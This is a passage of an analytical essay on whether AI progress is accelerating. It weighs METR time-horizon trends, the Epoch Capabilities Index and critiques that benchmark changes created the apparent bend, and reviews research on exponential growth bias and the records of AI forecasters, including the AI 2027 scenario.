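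The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that METR has few such tasks and that their lengths are more often guesses than measurements. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

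The ceiling on the time horizons METR can measure makes it especially hard to test whether doubling times keep shrinking. The faster horizons grow, the sooner they reach that ceiling, which leaves fewer usable observations of the later doublings.

METR has also compared its exponential with a hyperbolic curve and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it can't show whether growth has since become superexponential.

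### Measurements from autumn 2026

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included longer tasks, which partly addressed the ceiling. Faisal cites a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2024 and since 2023, so it doesn't suggest that doubling times have kept shrinking.

The reported horizons show a similar pattern. If GPT-6 Astra's September horizon of "about a work week" was about 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 121 days on average after Opus 4.6, compared with every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. This doesn't establish that growth slowed, because the newer value is imprecise and comes from different tasks. The figures are compatible with a pace that rose around 2024 and has stayed roughly constant since.

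The strongest evidence for a further speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports a 1.9-fold rise in Anthropic's pace since October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR measured this rise against the pace from March 2024 onward. That baseline starts around the time the ECI sped up, so Anthropic's gain would be a second speed-up on top of that one.

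Two rises in slope within two years would look much more like sustained acceleration than a single rise would. If Anthropic had been gaining 15 points a year and then sped up 1.9-fold, it would now be gaining about 28 a year. But the public ECI shows no comparable increase through September 2026. Both results can be right, because METR used Anthropic's own index and included unreleased models.

Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies by more than its confidence interval when METR changes its method. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rise at one company over about a year could be a jump or a one-time change in pace, and outsiders would need later measurements on the same index to tell.

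Measures of real work are just as inconclusive so far. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks rose sharply between March and October, but showing a change in the rate of improvement requires measurements from at least three dates, not two. Naam finds that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against rapid growth on this kind of work, but four months is too short to show the longer trend.

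Revenue is a measure of progress that has a longer record and doesn't rely on benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. By these estimates, revenue has grown superexponentially.

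The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when every company grows at a constant rate. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold, because the faster company makes up a growing share of it. The growth rate stops rising once the faster company accounts for nearly all the revenue, unless that company speeds up too.

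### Whether the tests themselves created the bend

Critics who doubt that anyone has a true scale of AI ability suspect that the ECI and METR's chart both steepen in 2024 because harder tests, which separate models more sharply, replace easier ones.

Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do especially well. The critics calculate that these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in Epoch AI's model, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score.

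The ECI should correct for this, because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But its fitting procedure pulls extreme slopes closer together. When the critics remove that adjustment, they find that the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. The index also assumes that all benchmarks follow S-curves with the same basic shape. If either choice leaves some of the extra steepness uncorrected, it appears in the index as extra ability.

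Similarly, 66 of METR's 228 tasks are very short and usually test a single action, while most of the rest are longer projects. As in the calculation of step accuracy, a small improvement in accuracy per step has a much larger effect on long tasks. If an AI's accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate rises by 4 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 8% to 61% on a 50-step task.

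The critics note that the share of tasks completed by leading models starts to climb faster at around 25%, close to the point where models have passed most of the short tasks and begin to make progress on the longer ones. They also cite an odd result from METR's analysis. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had improved. METR's formula uses one slope for all tasks, which the critics think is a compromise between two groups of tasks with different slopes. METR's explanation is that strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which its curve doesn't allow for. Both explanations could be partly right.

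The objection also fits Epoch AI's other results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a relatively shallow slope, where no change of tests could create a bend in the trend. In the mathematics index, the one benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% shallower than those of the newer benchmarks.

### Weighing the objection

Epoch AI checked the robustness of its analysis by repeating it with four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a record on release, and another covered the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available each day. One of these kept the score constant between releases, while the other drew a line from each record to the next.

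The conclusions held in all four versions, so frequent releases or an unusual selection of models probably didn't create the speed-up. But none of the checks changed the benchmarks or the assumed S-curve, so they can't rule out a distortion shared by the measures. The critics are right that agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons isn't independent confirmation.

The distortion may still be too small to explain the whole speed-up. If newer benchmarks are twice as steep as older ones but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains on them by about a third. A true 1.4-fold speed-up would then appear as the 1.9-fold rise that Epoch AI found. The critics would need to show a larger error in the assumed shape of the curves to explain the entire rise.

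*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's original paper, estimated the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the very short tasks. The growth rate was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. If moving from short tasks to long ones had caused a large bend, growth on the long tasks alone should have been much faster. But the data ended in early 2025, before most of the rapid growth, and a trend covering about two years is imprecise.

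The later growth is harder to attribute to the division between short and long tasks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon, far beyond the shortest tasks. Horizons then doubled every 97 days up to Opus 4.6. Growth in 2024 is more doubtful because horizons were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

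Differences among the longer tasks could still have affected the result. But even without the public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, the doubling time is 122 days, well below the 174-day doubling time for the period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The suspected artefact therefore explains only part of the recent growth in time horizons.

### What data would settle it

Some of the necessary tests need no new models. METR could refit its existing results with different slopes for short and long tasks. If the speed-up came from the division between short and long tasks, it should shrink or disappear in the new fit. Epoch AI could recalculate its index using only benchmarks with scores for models from both before and after 2024, and try S-curves with different shapes.

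A stronger test would give old and new models the same set of tasks, covering a wide range of difficulty. This gets harder as companies withdraw old models. METR has already left some models out of its tests on an enlarged task set because they were no longer available, and models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would need significant changes to the software that runs them.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations for WeirdML's straight line by rerunning its problems with outside tools and more attempts, on models from before and after 2024. If the line then bent, Epoch AI's explanation would look right, since the problems would be the same. If it stayed straight, the critics' explanation would become more plausible, although WeirdML would still cover only one kind of work.

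None of these tests can show whether the pace will keep rising. To test that, forecasters would need to record their curves in advance and compare them with the scores of new models. If the ECI keeps gaining 14 points a year, it will be 28 points higher in two years. If the pace instead climbs steadily from 14 points a year now to 22 in two years, the ECI will be 36 points higher. The two forecasts differ by only 2 points after the first year, so a convincing test would probably need at least two years of models measured on a consistent scale.

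## How well people forecast curved trends

Anyone forecasting AI progress today has to judge how the curve will continue, because it will take two years for the data to show whether the pace is steady or rising. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1970s. Forecasters have also made enough AI predictions with dates attached to compare with the results, and they have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

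### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 and asked them to predict its value in 1979. The index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, growing about 2.7-fold each year. At that rate it would reach about 22,000, but 90% of the participants predicted less than half of that. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't improve their answers.

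Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. According to a later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, the answers of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants fitted a constant growth factor that was far too low, which differs slightly from the straight-line extrapolation psychologists often describe. If the true level multiplies by e^b each year, people continued it as if it multiplied by roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. At a β of 0.2, people expect something that doubles every year to double every five years, and they would put the 1979 index at about 400.

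In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated their balance at retirement. For example, someone who saves $1,000 a year at 7% interest has about $13,800 after ten years. A straight-line projection from that gives about $55,000 after 40 years, but the actual balance would be about $200,000.

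During the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans also perceived the growth in cases as linear. In this case, instruction helped. Warning people about the bias raised their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing.

The choice of scale also affects how well people forecast growth. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar presented growth as a falling series instead of a rising one, much as one could report land area per person instead of people per square kilometre. This made the bias considerably smaller, and about a quarter of the participants shown the series as numbers extrapolated it correctly.

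### What the experiments leave out

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots. They varied the type of growth, the amount of noise, the axis scale, and whether people answered by pointing or with a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. They underestimated exponential trends, though less so on a logarithmic axis.

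These findings may not apply to people who forecast AI for a living. On the logarithmic charts that METR publishes, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and people extend straight lines well. None of these experiments tested specialists who work with such charts every day.

Specialists also have to judge whether the growth will continue, a question the experimenters had settled in advance. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most processes of this kind have a limited capacity, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. A participant who reasonably doubted that pollution could rise another 150-fold in five years would have been counted as biased.

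### Expecting the slowdown too early

Professional modellers can underestimate growth by assuming that it is about to slow. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, compares projections from many editions with the capacity actually added. The IEA repeatedly expected yearly additions of solar capacity to level off, but they kept growing.

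When yearly additions stay flat, total capacity grows in a straight line. If additions instead grow by 25% a year, a forecast that they will stay flat is only 20% too low after one year, but over five years developers install about twice as much new capacity as it predicted.

The IEA says its main projections show what would follow from stated policies and are not forecasts. This distinction would explain a single miss better than a long run of misses in the same direction.

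In a similar example from Scott Alexander's post, the United Nations kept predicting that declining birth rates would soon flatten. But Alexander chose both examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often an expected slowdown arrives on time.

### AI results that beat the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. On three AI benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The olympiad result, which came in July 2025, surprised them most, and superforecasters had given it a probability of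 2.3%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. A general tendency to underestimate growth would not explain these overestimates.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation works equally well for AI.

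The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

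The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show more about the curve people had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Participants forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The table adds the doubling times that their median forecasts imply, assuming the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

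| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of 8-hour horizon | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 years |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two medians.

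For 2026, the experts' median implies almost exactly the doubling time that METR had found for 2019 to 2025. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may have used an exponential with an outdated growth rate. They may instead have used a straight line, which looks like an exponential over a little more than one doubling.

For later years, all three groups seem to have expected growth to slow sharply. The change from 7 months to 34 is too large to dismiss, even though medians from two separate questions don't have to lie on one curve. If the 50% horizon reached about 40 hours in September, METR's usual ratio implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. In that case, AI reached or nearly reached the eight-hour milestone about four years before the experts' median date.

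### AI 2027 and forecasts that ran ahead

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario. It measured the pace of progress on each outcome relative to the scenario, and found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on the averaging method. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the forecasters preferred to average within each category first.

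One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The time horizon was on schedule, at 104%, when compared with a typical curve from the model, but at 66% when compared with the erroneous curve that had circulated with the scenario.

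*AI 2027* depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That estimate stretches the timeline evenly, so it assumes that the scenario's growth curve has the right shape. A check on 2025 is a weak test of that assumption, because the scenario hardly differs from a plain exponential that early. Most of its acceleration comes in 2027, once AI has taken over much of the research.

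In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a working figure. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't show that progress had caught up. They said their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI. The scenario had also expected China to consolidate its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

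Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their assessment after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of this somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting.

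*AI 2027* looks too fast on time horizons. A typical curve from its model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A horizon of about 8 hours in September that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about two working days by then, a seventh as long. Progress can therefore be far behind the scenario on this measure even if it is ahead on another.

Other forecasters also moved their dates later for a while. On the prediction website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that three of the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved them earlier again in 2026. These changes show only what people thought at the time, because nobody can score the dates yet.

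### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, accepts that trend extrapolation predicts progress fairly well on tasks AI can already do to some extent. But he argues that there is no trend to extend for tasks where AI still fails completely, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks.

Erdil's evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer had written explicit rules. Later in the decade, a popular book described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. A 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil considers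 that estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but not for systems that can do new kinds of work.

If Erdil is right, forecasts should be worst for tasks on which AI starts near zero. The olympiad, the hard programming problems and the ARC-AGI-3 games fit this. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% to 63% in half a year. A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 fits less well. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 40.7%, and their median forecast was 40%. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% around the time of the survey, which would have helped respondents who knew about it. Their forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, was 20 percentage points too low, even though AI already scored 35% on it.

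For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil recommends reasoning from the resources of the human brain. Developers can already match its estimated computing power and, for most tasks, its training data, but not the efficiency of its learning algorithm. He assumes that finding such an algorithm will take a total of between 10³⁰ operations, an upper bound on what developers have already used, and 10⁴⁵, a limit on what evolution could have used, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to be enough. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the chance should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

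Nobody can check that estimate yet, but an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which also compared AI with the brain, went wrong. According to Alexander's review of her forecast, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain. She had taken her figure mainly from a study of one image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. So a forecast from first principles can still depend on an extrapolated growth rate.

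Erdil's warning applies to some of METR's newest tests. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a single useful evaluation. A score of zero gives forecasters no slope to extend, so they can't tell from it whether the first success is months or decades away.

### Separating the sources of error

In the 2025 survey, the same people predicted both benchmark scores and AI's wider effects, so their answers help show where forecasts go wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

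| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

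The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because of the starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was for 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still too low by a factor of 1.4, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

A forecaster can also be wrong about the test. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%.

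A forecaster can revise both the growth rate and the threshold without changing their view of the curve's shape. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. On a plain exponential, the faster doubling shortens a wait of nearly four years by about ten months. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or seven months.

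People predicted benchmark scores fairly well but overestimated how much public concern would follow. Rapid progress on benchmarks didn't make many more Americans see technology as the country's main problem. AI progress can also have a larger effect than expected. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did.

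This link is also why a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about when such machines will arrive largely because they disagree about how much can be inferred from benchmark scores. Both could predict next year's scores correctly while their predicted arrival dates remained decades apart.
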